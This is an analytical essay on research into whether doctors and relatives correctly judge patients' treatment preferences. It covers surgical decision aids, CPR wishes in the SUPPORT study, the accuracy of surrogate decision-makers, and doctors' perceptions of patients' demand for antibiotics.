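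Cheng and colleagues, with many more trials, found that the choice of invasive treatment fell by only 3%, with a margin of error from a 10% decrease to a 4% increase. They had some concerns about bias in 48 of the 58 reports, often because the trial's protocol hadn't been published. They also used patients' stated preferences where a trial didn't report which treatment patients actually had. Still, their result is poor support for the claim by Mulley and colleagues that well-informed patients consume "much less" medicine.

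Information can change patients' choices even when its average effect is near zero. Cheng and colleagues found that the effect on choices varied with the type of surgery, and the back pain figures show how such differences can cancel out. Of 100 patients with herniated discs and 100 with spinal stenosis, a total of 76 would choose surgery without full information and 71 would choose it with full information. The overall rate would fall by only 2.5 percentage points, although at least 25 people would choose differently.

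### How many patients change their minds

Opposite changes can also cancel out among patients with a single condition. A randomised trial normally observes each patient's choice either with the aid or without it, so nobody knows what that patient would have chosen in the other group. In the trial on uterine bleeding, the rate of surgery was 10 points lower with the aid and interview. This could mean that 10 women in every 100 switched away from surgery and nobody switched towards it, or that 25 switched away and 15 switched towards it, so that 40 changed their minds. At most, 86 could have changed their minds, if all 48 who would have had surgery switched away from it and 38 others switched towards it.

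The table gives these limits for each study, taking its percentages at face value.

| Condition | Surgery without full information | Surgery with it | Fewest who changed, per 100 | Most who changed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uterine bleeding | 48% | 38% | 10 | 86 |
| Angina | 75% | 58% | 17 | 67 |
| Herniated disc | 47% | 32% | 15 | 79 |
| Spinal stenosis | 29% | 39% | 10 | 68 |

Mulley and colleagues argue that the size of the change, whatever its direction, indicates how common misdiagnosis is. This would hold if they had counted the individual patients who switched, but they have only net differences. A net difference gives the minimum number of patients who changed their minds but barely limits how high the true number could be.

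Even the lower limit depends on the difference being real. If the angina percentages apply to all 187 patients, the margin of error puts the 17-point difference between about 4 and about 30 points.

Asking each patient before and after the aid would show who switched, but some patients give different answers to the same question a week apart without having learned anything. To allow for this, researchers would need a second group that answers twice without seeing the aid.

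### From changed choices to wrong guesses

Mulley and colleagues conclude from the prostate pilot that surgeons had "systematically and dramatically overestimated" how much patients wanted relief from symptoms. But the pilot, like other information studies, didn't measure what surgeons thought their patients wanted. A surgeon may have recommended the operation on medical grounds without considering the patient's wishes.

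Surgeons' error rate can be lower or higher than the share of patients who would change their minds if informed. Suppose again that 40 women in 100 would do so. A surgeon who takes every uninformed choice at face value misjudges all 40, while one who foresees 30 of the changes misjudges only 10. The error rate can also exceed 40%, because a surgeon can misread some of the 60 women whose choice would stay the same, for example by assuming that a woman who firmly wants to avoid surgery would accept it.

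The inference can be defended where the surgeon recommends an operation and the patient simply agrees, as Susan did. In recommending it, he is presumably assuming that she would still want it if she understood everything, even if he never puts this into words. If she would in fact refuse, he has made a preference misdiagnosis. This defence doesn't work where the patient insists and the surgeon gives in.

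The British prostate trial suggests that patients are not usually insistent. Under usual care, only 4% of the men thought they had mainly or entirely made the decision themselves, compared with 32% of those who received the aid. Their general practitioners thought the patient had mainly made the decision in 25% of cases under usual care. If that gap is typical, doctors sometimes believe they are following a patient's wishes when the patient believes he is following the doctor's advice, and neither has worked out what the patient wants. But the trial was small, and it concerned general practitioners rather than surgeons.

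If a patient has had an operation she would have refused, it matters little to her whether her surgeon misread her wishes or never considered them, but the remedy depends on which happened. A surgeon who misreads patients needs feedback on his guesses, while one who reads them well but leaves them uninformed needs to explain more. A prediction study could distinguish between these surgeons if the patients used a decision aid before stating their preferences.

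### Can the aid itself sway people?

All these inferences assume that a patient's choice after using an aid is closer to her informed preference than the choice she would have made without it. An aid that dwelt on the risks of surgery could lower the rate of surgery without properly informing patients. Hollands and colleagues found that the prostate aids did not always present risks equally, and that only some covered watchful waiting. An aid that leaves out waiting would tend to push men towards treatment. In the review by Cheng and colleagues, all the aids compared the options fairly, but information about impartial review was incomplete for 33 of the 58.

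In *Patient reactions to a program designed to facilitate patient participation*, Barry, Fowler and colleagues, including Mulley, (1995) looked for bias in the original prostate programme. They enrolled 421 men at three urology practices, and the 373 who gave usable ratings generally found the programme clear and balanced. This is somewhat reassuring, but a man who knows little about prostate surgery beyond what the programme told him would have trouble noticing what it left out.

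Their evidence on how the men chose is more persuasive. Men who rated their current symptoms negatively had seven times the odds of choosing surgery, and men who rated the prospect of sexual problems negatively had one-fifth the odds. Suppose a man with neither concern has a 10% chance of choosing surgery, or odds of 1 to 9. If he rated his symptoms negatively, the odds would rise to 7 to 9, a chance of about 44%. If he also rated the prospect of sexual problems negatively, they would fall to 1.4 to 9, or about 13%. A programme that simply frightened men away from surgery would not produce such a strong link between their choices and how they rated their symptoms.

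However, every man in the study saw the programme, so the link might have been just as strong without it. The programme may also have influenced how the men felt about sexual problems, so its tone could have affected even the choices that fit their ratings.

The trials in other conditions are better evidence that decision aids don't generally push people away from surgery. Informed patients with spinal stenosis chose surgery more often, and Cheng and colleagues found no clear overall reduction. A particular aid could still be biased. These results also remove one of the reasons Mulley and colleagues gave for expecting large savings.

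Patients without a decision aid are influenced too. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* warns that doctors naturally tend to think the right treatment is the one they specialise in, or the one their hospital performs most. An aid could be just as biased, but outsiders can read it, compare it with the evidence and correct it, while a surgeon's description of the options usually isn't recorded.

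## Life-prolonging treatment: predicting the wishes of the seriously ill

Unlike the surgical studies, research on life-prolonging treatment has recorded what doctors thought a particular patient wanted. Most of it concerns cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a heart that has stopped beating. Hospital staff normally attempt CPR unless a doctor has written a do-not-resuscitate order, so a patient who would refuse it may receive it anyway if her doctor doesn't know. In the largest study, doctors predicted patients' wishes somewhat better than chance but were often wrong or unsure. Relatives, who usually decide for patients who can't, are wrong about a third of the time. Most attempts to improve either group's predictions have failed.

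### What doctors knew in the SUPPORT study

SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, enrolled 9,105 adults with life-threatening illnesses at five American teaching hospitals. Nearly half of them died within six months. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reported that only 47% of physicians in SUPPORT knew when their patients preferred to avoid CPR.

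*Preferences for Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Teno, Hakim and colleagues, 1995) gives the full results behind that figure. Within days of enrolment, interviewers asked patients whether, in their current condition, they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped. Interviewers also asked each patient's physician what they thought the patient would want. Patients and physicians could both answer that they didn't know.

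| What the patient wanted | Physician right | Physician believed the opposite | Physician didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPR (1,513 patients) | 861 (57%) | 258 (17%) | 394 (26%) |
| No CPR (808 patients) | 380 (47%) | 249 (31%) | 179 (22%) |

Another 315 patients were undecided, and physicians believed that 42% of these wanted CPR and 22% didn't.

The usual summary, that 53% of physicians didn't know when patients wanted to avoid CPR, combines physicians who admitted they didn't know with those who confidently believed the patient wanted it. The distinction matters because physicians in the second group had no reason to ask. The summary also leaves out the patients who wanted CPR. Physicians wrongly thought that 258 of these patients would refuse it, slightly more than the 249 patients they wrongly thought would want it. The figures therefore don't show that physicians err only towards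 too much treatment.

Physicians did know something about individual patients. In the 1,748 cases where patient and physician both gave a definite answer, they agreed in 71%, while someone who always guessed that the patient wanted CPR would have been right in 64%. Kappa, the agreement corrected for chance, works out at about 0.37.

Many of the answers that Teno and colleagues counted as patients' wishes were guesses too. If a patient couldn't answer, the researchers used the answer given by her surrogate, the person who would decide for her. Judging from the numbers of interviews, between 40% and 59% of the answers must have come from surrogates. Some of the physicians' apparent mistakes may therefore have been surrogates' mistakes, although the results were similar when the researchers analyzed only the patients who had answered for themselves.

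The patients' own answers may not have been informed preferences either. *Factors that predict outcome of intensive care treatment in very elderly patients* (de Rooij, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2005) describes a study of people aged 65 and over in which 41% wanted CPR at first, but only 22% did after learning that the chance of survival was 10–17%. Some SUPPORT physicians may therefore have been marked wrong even though they correctly judged what their patients would have wanted if informed.

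Mistakes also depended on the patient's age. According to de Rooij and colleagues, an analysis of 4,556 SUPPORT patients found that 79% of the time, physicians wrongly believed that patients over 80 did not want life-extending care, compared with 36% of the time for patients under 50. These are presumably percentages of the patients in each age group who wanted such care.

Physicians' beliefs seem to have affected the care patients received. Among patients who wanted to avoid CPR, the hospital stay cost an estimated $20,527 if the physician knew this and $26,771 if the physician believed the opposite, after adjustment for age, illness and other differences. The margins of error overlap, and families or physicians who favour intensive treatment may differ in ways the adjustment missed. Still, one would expect such a gap if doctors treat patients according to what they think the patients want.

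### Why the SUPPORT intervention failed

In its second phase, SUPPORT tested a remedy with 4,804 patients. The researchers grouped physicians by specialty and randomly assigned each group to the intervention or to usual care. Physicians assigned to the intervention received estimates of each patient's chance of survival for every day up to six months, likely result of CPR and risk of disability at two months. A specially trained nurse met repeatedly with the patient, family, physician and hospital staff. She asked about the patient's preferences, explained likely outcomes and encouraged the physician and patient to talk.

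None of the five outcomes the trial was meant to improve changed significantly. The rate and timing of do-not-resuscitate orders hardly differed (adjusted ratio 1.02, margin of error 0.90 to 1.15). Patients spent just as long in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before they died, and reported no less pain. The hospitals used no fewer resources.

The result for physicians' knowledge is less clear. Physicians in the intervention group were somewhat more likely to know that a patient didn't want CPR (adjusted ratio 1.22, margin of error 0.99 to 1.49). That range is compatible with both no effect and a worthwhile improvement. The nurses may have taught physicians something about their patients' wishes without changing what the physicians did.

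The most obvious reason for the failure is that physicians and patients didn't talk more. Only 40% of patients in the intervention group discussed CPR with their physician, compared with 37% of the others. The nurse could encourage a conversation, but the physician or the patient could still avoid it, and many patients apparently wanted to. *Patient preferences for communication with physicians*, a study of seriously ill hospital patients, found that most of those who had not discussed their preferences for end-of-life care did not wish to. According to the same study, however, these patients may receive treatment they don't want.

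Connors and colleagues put more emphasis on hospital routine. They concluded that giving doctors and patients more opportunities to communicate may not be enough to change established practices. In the first phase, physicians wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death. This looks like a habit of waiting until resuscitation was plainly hopeless, which would delay the order even if the physician had known the patient's wishes for weeks. The trial can't show how much each explanation contributed, but hospital routine fits the unchanged orders particularly well.

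### The Taiwanese survey

A survey in Taiwan found a much larger gap than SUPPORT did. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (*Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, 2015) sent questionnaires to physicians in community practice and to two patients of each physician who replied. Nearly 90% of the 314 patients favoured supportive care over life-prolonging treatment at the end of life, but only 15.8% of the 177 physicians believed their patients had this preference.

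The remaining 84% of physicians were divided. Almost half of all physicians said that their patients had no preference, and about a third said that their patients favoured life-prolonging treatment. A doctor might naturally answer "no preference" if he thinks that his patients differ, or if he has never asked them. But only about one in three of the physicians who named a preference chose supportive care, so physicians did misjudge their patients' wishes if the patients' answers are a good guide to what they would want when dying.

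There are good reasons to doubt that they are. The patients' average age was 41, and they were imagining a terminal illness rather than facing one. People who are ill can feel differently. In the older study, cancer patients would accept harsh chemotherapy for a far smaller chance of cure than members of the public would. About 60% of the physicians had cared for terminally ill patients and may have been thinking of them. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that people interested in palliative care may have been more likely to respond.

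The survey compared groups and, unlike SUPPORT, did not test whether a physician knew what a particular patient wanted. It provides some evidence that family doctors in Taiwan underestimated how attractive supportive care seems to fairly young people, but it doesn't show that they misjudged 84% of their dying patients.

### Are relatives better than doctors?

Many patients can't say what they want by the time someone must decide about life support. The usual rule is substituted judgement, under which the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test surrogates by describing imaginary illnesses to patients who can still answer. The patients say what they would want in each case, and the surrogates try to predict their answers.

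Relatives generally predict patients' wishes better than doctors do. *Accuracy of primary care and hospital-based physicians' predictions of elderly outpatients' treatment preferences* (Coppola, Ditto and colleagues, 2001) compared the predictions of family members, patients' own primary care physicians, and hospital physicians who had never met the patients, and found that family members did best. A much smaller study in Puerto Rico, *Substituted judgement* (1999), also found that relatives agreed with patients more often than physicians did in all three of its imaginary situations.

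When they misjudged a patient's wishes in the Puerto Rico study, relatives tended to withhold life support that the patient wanted, while physicians tended to provide life support that the patient didn't want. According to the study, others had found the reverse. The difference could be cultural, as suggested in the study, or just chance, since the study included only 20 patients.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer in 68% of 19,526 comparisons, which covered 151 imaginary situations. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would appoint. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, put the error rate at between a third and a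 half. The pooled error rate of 32% is at the low end of that range.

The average of 68% seems to refute the claim that surrogates do no better than chance. One source of that claim, the Puerto Rican study *Substituted judgement*, treated every kappa below 0.4 as chance level, when chance level is 0. If half of patients want a treatment and half refuse it, a surrogate with a kappa of 0.39 would be right almost 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The study could therefore have reported that surrogates did no better than chance even if they were as accurate as those in the pooled studies.

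But 68% accuracy doesn't prove that surrogates know much about the individual patient. If 80% of patients refuse a treatment and surrogates predict refusal 80% of the time, they would be right 68% of the time by chance, which is a kappa of 0. When wishes are evenly split, 68% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of 0.36.

### Why accuracy varies so much

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) lists many studies of surrogates, and their average accuracy differs widely between studies. Three of the studies used the same questionnaire about life support. In one, with 401 pairs, surrogates were right about 74% of the time. In another, husbands averaged 69% and wives 74%. In the third, with 60 pairs, the average was 39%.

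Accuracy depends partly on the situation people have to imagine. *Family decision making at end of life*, a review of 51 studies, found that surrogates predicted better in extreme situations and when they had to choose one of the options offered. Nearly everyone may refuse a ventilator in a permanent coma, so predicting refusal is easy. Opinions differ more about treatment after a stroke that leaves someone disabled but conscious. A study can therefore report high accuracy because its questions were easy.

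Accuracy also depends on the number of possible answers. Random guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only 20% of the time with five equally common answers from "definitely want" to "definitely don't want". If a patient answers "probably not" and her daughter predicts "definitely not", the prediction is wrong under a strict scoring rule, though both answers would lead to the same decision. Accuracy of 39% on such a scale could therefore be more impressive than 60% on yes-or-no questions.

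Even within one study, accuracy varies widely around the average. A Canadian team found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes 71% of the time for severe dementia but only 36% of the time for a stroke. A relative who reliably predicts what a patient would want in one illness may therefore predict poorly in another.

### Attempts to improve the guesses

The standard remedy is an advance directive, a document in which a person states what treatment she would want if she could no longer decide. *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto, Danks and colleagues, 2001) tested it with 401 older outpatients and the surrogates they had chosen. The surrogates predicted the patients' wishes about four treatments in nine illness scenarios. A control group did this without seeing a directive. The other surrogates first read one the patient had completed, which described either her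 wishes in particular scenarios or her general values, and half of them also discussed it with her.

None of the four versions made surrogates significantly more accurate in any scenario or for any treatment. Discussion did make some pairs feel that the surrogate understood the patient better. This is worrying because a surrogate who feels better informed without being more accurate has less reason to check her guesses.

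Coppola and colleagues gave the same kinds of directive to doctors. The directives didn't improve primary care physicians' predictions, but one about particular scenarios improved some predictions by hospital physicians. This is probably because the hospital physicians had never met the patients and so started with less information. If so, directives are most useful in an emergency, when a stranger must decide quickly and no relative is present.

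Letting surrogates listen to the patient discuss her values had little effect in a 1997 trial of 60 older women and their surrogates. Agreement between surrogate and patient was significantly higher in only 3 of 30 comparisons, and one or two of those could have been significant by chance. Clayton and colleagues report that the surrogates who listened were more accurate than those who didn't, but the trial supports this much more weakly than their statement suggests.

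A video produced a far more striking result in a 2009 trial by Volandes and colleagues, but the trial included only 14 pairs of patients and surrogates. All the surrogates in the group that saw the video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with 33% of those who only heard a description. One or two different answers would have changed these percentages greatly. If the patients watched too, the video may also have led both patients and surrogates to prefer comfort care, which would make them agree more often even if the surrogates had learned nothing about the patients.

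Studies without random assignment have sometimes suggested that surrogates predict patients' wishes much better after talking with them. In Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the two had discussed end-of-life care in detail, which would raise accuracy from, say, 60% to 74%. A later analysis of 2,750 pairs found no such advantage for surrogates who had talked informally with the patient or held a formal power of attorney.

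The randomised trial by Ditto and colleagues deserves more weight than either, because families who talk about dying without prompting probably also know each other better in other ways, so their accuracy may not be due to the talking. The pooled review by Shalowitz and colleagues also found no gain from earlier discussion of the patient's treatment preferences. Long or repeated conversations might work better than the single discussion in the trial, but the existing evidence doesn't show that they do.

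Despite these failures, directives are still useful when they clearly refuse treatment in the situation that arises, because a surrogate can read out the refusal without predicting anything. Ditto's trial tested whether directives help people predict wishes across many situations. This task is harder and more common, because few documents anticipate the exact decision that arises.

### Chemotherapy or comfort care

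In the Dutch study of pancreatic cancer by Graus and colleagues, the oncologist's view differed from the patient's in 37% of cases. The study suggests that doctors' views match some patients' views much better than others.

| What the patient preferred after using the decision aid | Patients | Oncologist favoured something else |
|---|---|---|
| FOLFIRINOX, an intensive combination of chemotherapy drugs | 27 | 2 (7%) |
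| Nab-paclitaxel with gemcitabine, another chemotherapy | 22 | 11 (50%) |
| Supportive care alone | 10 | 9 (90%) |

The researchers asked the oncologists which treatment they advised, not what they thought the patient wanted, so the results don't show that oncologists recognise a wish for drugs and overlook a wish for comfort. The paper calls the oncologists' answers "preferences", which makes them sound more like the patients' answers than they were.

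The uneven pattern could also arise if oncologists ignored patients' wishes. An oncologist who recommended FOLFIRINOX to everybody would match all 27 patients who wanted it and none of the other 32. In fact, oncologists recommended it to 25 of the 27 patients who wanted it but to only five of the ten who wanted supportive care. Some of this difference may have medical reasons, because frailer patients were probably both less suited to the intensive drugs and less keen on them.

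The selection of patients made agreement on supportive care even less likely. Graus and colleagues point out that doctors were unlikely to offer the decision aid to patients for whom supportive care was clearly the only sensible option. Oncologists would have agreed most readily with these patients about forgoing chemotherapy.

The treatment patients went on to receive is more troubling than the 90%. Only 44% of those who preferred supportive care (apparently four out of nine) received it, compared with 91% of those who preferred FOLFIRINOX. Every patient whose clinician favoured supportive care received it. The numbers are very small, and patients may have changed their minds at the follow-up consultation for good reasons. Still, these results are what one would expect if patients found it harder to refuse chemotherapy against advice than to accept it on advice.

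In a survey at the start, only 3% of the clinicians thought that with the decision aid, patients would more often choose a treatment other than the one the clinician preferred. Graus and colleagues contrast this with the 37% disagreement, but the two figures aren't comparable. The clinicians were predicting whether disagreement would increase, and nobody had measured how common it was before the aid.

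### Wishes that change

In the Dutch study, the follow-up typically took place four days after the consultation, and patients may have changed their minds in between. Preferences often change over longer periods. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care were stable. At that rate, a relative who perfectly remembered what a patient once said would be right about her current wishes only about 70% of the time, hardly better than the 68% accuracy of surrogates in prediction studies.

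Some of the instability may be hesitation rather than a change of heart. Suppose that each patient has a settled preference for or against a treatment but gives the answer that matches it only with probability *p*, because she is tired, uncertain or reads the question differently. Two of her answers will agree if both match her settled preference or neither does:

P(same answer twice) = p² + (1 − p)²

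This equals 70% when *p* is about 0.82. Someone who knew every patient's settled preference would then still mispredict 18% of single answers. If this were the whole explanation, surrogates' 68% accuracy should be compared with 82% rather than 100%, and more than half of their apparent errors would be unavoidable.

If wishes really do change, the limit on how well anyone can predict them depends on how old the information is. A doctor can ask a conscious patient again, and SUPPORT's interviews tested physicians on what patients wanted that week. A patient who has lost the ability to decide can't update her answer, so surrogates, written directives and statistical models all depend on what she said or did before. Nobody can find out whether her illness would have changed her mind.

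## Antibiotics: when doctors overestimate what patients expect

Antibiotics kill bacteria but do nothing against viruses, which cause most coughs and colds. A doctor who prescribes one for a cold probably has no medical reason to, and doctors often say that the patient wanted it. To check this, researchers have asked patients before the visit what they expected, and asked doctors afterwards what they thought the patients expected. Prescribing matches the doctors' guesses much more closely than the patients' answers. Doctors often think patients expect antibiotics when they don't, but they miss even more patients who do, so they don't overestimate demand overall.

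### Four studies of the guess

Three of the four main studies covered all types of medicine, and one covered only antibiotics. *Prescribing behaviour in clinical practice* (Cockburn and Pit, 1997) surveyed 22 general practitioners in Newcastle, Australia, and 336 of their patients who had a newly diagnosed condition. *The influence of patients' hopes of receiving a prescription on doctors' perceptions* (Britten and Ukoumunne, 1997) surveyed 15 general practitioners and 544 patients in southeast London.

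The antibiotic study, reported in *The relationship between perceived parental expectations and pediatrician antimicrobial prescribing behavior* (Mangione-Smith, McGlynn and colleagues, 1999), included ten American paediatricians and 306 parents of children with ear pain, throat pain, a cough or congestion. *Online commentary during the physical examination* (Mangione-Smith, Stivers and colleagues, 2003) gives the accuracy figures for the same visits. *Importance of patient pressure and perceived pressure and perceived medical need* (Little, Dorward and colleagues, 2004) covers 30 doctors and 847 patients around Southampton, England. The researchers asked patients whether they hoped for a prescription of any kind, an examination, a test or a referral, and asked doctors how much pressure they felt to provide each.

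| Study | Doctor right when the patient wanted or expected a prescription | Doctor right when the patient didn't | Link between prescribing and the doctor's perception | Link between prescribing and the patient's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockburn and Pit | 65% | 80% | Odds 10.1 times as high | Odds 2.9 times as high |
| Britten and Ukoumunne | About 75% | About 77% | Strongest predictor | Weaker predictor |
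| Mangione-Smith and colleagues | 41% | 73% | 62% against 7% in viral illness | None found |
| Little and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Odds 2.9 times as high | Weaker than perceived pressure |

The London accuracy figures are estimates from the paper's totals, and they count a doctor who was unsure as not perceiving a wish.

The paediatricians were the least accurate. Of every 100 parents, 50 expected antibiotics, but the doctors recognised this in only about 20 of them. They also wrongly thought that about 14 of the other 50 expected antibiotics. Their judgements matched the parents' expectations 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (kappa = 0.14). The median visit lasted four minutes, so the doctors had little time to find out more.

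These doctors underestimated total demand, perceiving an expectation in 34% of visits when 50% of parents had one. The London doctors also underestimated it, but by less (56% against 67%). *Antibiotics Usage and Avoidance in Germany and Poland*, which surveyed separate groups of doctors and patients, found that doctors overestimated demand. German doctors thought that 38% of patients demand antibiotics, while 31% of patients said they do; in Poland the figures were 37% and 22%. But the doctors also overestimated how many patients try to avoid antibiotics. They mainly overlooked indifference, which 38% of German and 49% of Polish patients reported.

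Even a doctor who correctly perceives what a patient expects may misjudge what the patient would want if informed. The Australian and American researchers asked how necessary people thought the medicine was, which is a belief about treatment more than a wish. A parent who thinks antibiotics cure colds may expect a prescription but no longer want it after learning that they don't. Britten and Ukoumunne cite a study of sore throats in which 99% of patients who were simply given an antibiotic prescription used it, compared with 31% of those who had the option of not using it.

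### How closely prescribing follows the guess

The Australian study's odds ratio of 10.1 is very large. If a patient has a 30% chance of a prescription when the doctor perceives no expectation, multiplying the odds by 10.1 raises the chance to 81%. Multiplying them by 2.9, the ratio for the patient's own expectation, raises it only to 55%.

The American result looks even more striking because the paediatricians' prescribing for viral illness had no detectable link to what parents actually expected. However, the 62% comes from few visits. In the later analysis, doctors perceived an expectation in only 28 of 154 viral cases and prescribed antibiotics in 14 of those 28 (50%). Missing recordings and statistical adjustment probably explain the gap between 62% and 50%.

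The paediatricians' beliefs about what parents wanted may also have affected their diagnoses. They diagnosed a bacterial illness in 70% of children whose parents they thought wanted antibiotics, compared with 31% of the others. Some doctors may have leaned towards a diagnosis that would justify the prescription. Alternatively, when a child looked sicker, doctors may have been more likely both to diagnose a bacterial illness and to assume that the parent wanted antibiotics.

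Little and colleagues tried to separate the effect of perceived pressure from that of illness by asking doctors how much each patient medically needed the treatment. Perceived need was the strongest predictor of prescribing, and adjusting for it changed the estimates for pressure by more than half. The earlier studies did not adjust for medical need, so they may have exaggerated the effect of perceived expectations. After the adjustment, the odds of a prescription were still nearly three times as high when doctors felt pressure, though the confidence interval was wide (1.16 to 7.08). Doctors saw little or no medical need for 19% of the prescriptions they wrote.

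Domen, Aabenhus and colleagues (2025) found the same link more recently in *The effect of a GP's perception of a patient request for antibiotics*, which covered 4,982 consultations for coughs and sore throats in 18 European countries in early 2020. The odds of an antibiotic prescription were 4.35 times as high when the doctor perceived a request, after adjustment for severity, fever, age and other factors. The odds ratio was highest, at nearly 14, for influenza-like illness, which is usually viral. Doctors perceived a request from 49% of patients in Greece but only 2% in Germany. Because nobody asked the patients, the study can't show whether Greek patients request antibiotics more often or Greek doctors are quicker to perceive a request.

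### What doctors mistake for a demand

Parents seldom ask for antibiotics outright. *What do parents want when it comes to prescribing antibiotics?*, Mangione-Smith's account of the American study for paediatricians, reports that parents asked for them directly in 1% of visits and mentioned them indirectly in another 10%. Parents who expected antibiotics were no more likely to mention them than parents who didn't. Doctors mostly had to guess parents' expectations from less direct remarks.

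Stivers, Mangione-Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Why do physicians think parents expect antibiotics?*, used recordings of pediatric visits to identify which remarks misled doctors. One was the "candidate diagnosis", in which a parent suggests what is wrong instead of only listing symptoms, for example by saying she came to make sure her daughter didn't have another earache. The odds that the doctor perceived an expectation of antibiotics were more than five times as high when a parent did this, but it was not a reliable sign that the parent expected them (odds ratio 1.48, confidence interval 0.94 to 2.32). Resisting a viral diagnosis nearly tripled the odds that the doctor perceived an expectation, although parents who did so were, if anything, less likely to have reported one.

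Stivers and colleagues suggest that these parents may want reassurance that the child isn't seriously ill, or that they were right to come. A parent may also offer a diagnosis to show that she is looking after her child competently. These motives are plausible, but the recordings can't confirm them. Some parents may have been unwilling to admit on a questionnaire that they expected antibiotics, in which case some of the doctors' apparent mistakes were correct guesses.

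In a larger study, *Ruling Out the Need for Antibiotics*, Mangione-Smith, Elliott and colleagues (2006) filmed 522 visits to 38 paediatricians in Los Angeles. This time the results partly supported the doctors. An estimated 93% of parents who offered a candidate diagnosis expected antibiotics, compared with 66% of the others. But only 31 parents offered one, so candidate diagnoses could explain few of the doctors' perceptions of what parents expected.

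Questioning the treatment plan was more common and more misleading. A parent might say the recommended cough medicine wasn't working, or ask whether the child really didn't need antibiotics. Doctors were 20 percentage points more likely to think parents expected antibiotics when they questioned the plan, but these parents had been no more likely than others to expect them before the visit.

Doctors often seem to prompt parents' questions about the treatment plan. An estimated 41% of parents questioned the plan when the doctor explicitly ruled out antibiotics, compared with 17% when the doctor didn't. Mangione-Smith and colleagues think that being told what a child doesn't need can make a parent feel that the visit was unjustified. A doctor may therefore provoke a parent into defending the visit, interpret this as pressure for antibiotics and prescribe them. For viral illnesses, the estimated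 chance of an antibiotic prescription was 34% when doctors thought the parent expected one and 2% when they didn't.

### Teaching doctors to ask

Britten and Ukoumunne recommend asking patients what they expect, as do Little and colleagues. But judging expectations more accurately could by itself increase prescribing, because doctors overlook so many real ones. Suppose that 50 of 100 parents of children with viral illness expect antibiotics, and doctors think that 34 do. At the American rates, doctors prescribe 62% of the time when they think a parent expects antibiotics and 7% of the time when they don't, so they would write about 26 prescriptions. If they identified all 50 parents correctly and prescribed at the same rates, they would write about 35.

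Asking parents what they expect can reduce prescribing only if the doctor then responds with something other than a prescription. Mangione-Smith recommends a contingency plan, in which the doctor explains that the child doesn't need antibiotics now but should come back if she doesn't improve within a day or two. Parents who had expected antibiotics but didn't get them were significantly more satisfied when the doctor offered such a plan.

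Refusing antibiotics may also reduce satisfaction less than doctors think. In the 1999 study, parents were less satisfied when the doctor failed to communicate as they had expected, but not when the doctor withheld antibiotics they had expected. However, a review, *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, cites several studies in which patients who expected antibiotics and didn't get them were less satisfied.

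Communication training has reduced prescribing in several trials. *The Effectiveness of Small Group Education on Improving Antibiotic Prescribing* (Roche, Maher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of in-person training for general practitioners. Of the 15 that reported outcomes, 11 had positive results, such as less prescribing, and one had a mixed result. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to estimate an average effect. The review also cites a 2009 Dutch study in which doctors with advanced communication training prescribed antibiotics to 27% of patients, compared with 54% for doctors without it.

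These successes don't show much about whether asking patients what they expect helps. Eleven of the 19 studies taught communication, but only one of those covered managing patients' expectations. Others taught doctors to listen actively, explain risks and benefits or involve patients in the decision. *Effects of C-reactive protein rapid testing and communication skills training* is a more relevant trial. It tested a rapid blood test for inflammation and training that included drawing out patients' concerns. Antibiotic use fell significantly only in the group with enhanced communication and the option of interactive leaflets. The pandemic cut recruitment short, so the trial can't rule out a benefit from the blood test.

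Leaflets alone may achieve less, at least where doctors already prescribe few antibiotics. Plate, Di Gangi and colleagues (2024), in *Patient leaflets on respiratory tract infections did not improve shared decision making*, compared Swiss practices before and after they introduced leaflets and found no improvement in prescribing or shared decision-making.

Roche and colleagues report results on prescribing and on what doctors thought of the training, but not on whether doctors became better at judging what patients expected. The Dutch doctors may have halved their prescribing because they recognised that fewer patients wanted antibiotics than they had assumed, or because they learned to refuse patients who did. To tell which, a trial would have to record, in both groups, what patients expected before the visit and what the doctor thought they expected.

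### Do doctors blame patients for their own habits?

Doctors in all four main studies reported their perceptions after the consultation, when they already knew what they had prescribed. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics out of habit could justify it to himself afterwards by concluding that the patient wanted them. Cockburn and Pit raise this possibility, which would produce the same strong link between perception and prescribing even if the perception had no influence on the decision. Doctors also have a motive to justify their prescribing this way. *Pressure to prescribe*, an editorial in the BMJ, describes doctors who let pressure sway their judgement as doing so with a guilty conscience.

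Some of the evidence fits this reading. The London doctors admitted that 68 of their prescriptions were not strictly medically indicated, and they believed the patient had wanted 61 of these. Yet patients' actual hopes were unrelated to whether a prescription was medically indicated. In a hospital study in Kabul, *'They eat it like sweets'*, doctors talked about patients' expectations of antibiotics more than patients did, and 76% of patients said the doctor decides which medicine they get. But pharmacists there described patients who became angry when they didn't receive antibiotics, so patients' demand was not simply an excuse.

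The recordings are the best evidence that doctors don't invent the demand afterwards. Parents usually suggest a possible diagnosis at the start of a visit, before the doctor has decided anything, and these suggestions strongly predicted what the doctor later reported. Doctors were evidently responding to something parents said, even if they misunderstood it. The London doctors' reports of pressure also don't look like a simple excuse. Among patients they thought wanted a prescription, these doctors were less likely to prescribe when they felt pressured. Doctors looking for an excuse would report pressure mainly when they had prescribed.

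Perceived demand therefore probably causes some unnecessary prescribing, but the odds ratios overstate the effect. Asking doctors to record what they think the patient expects before they choose a treatment would give a better estimate.

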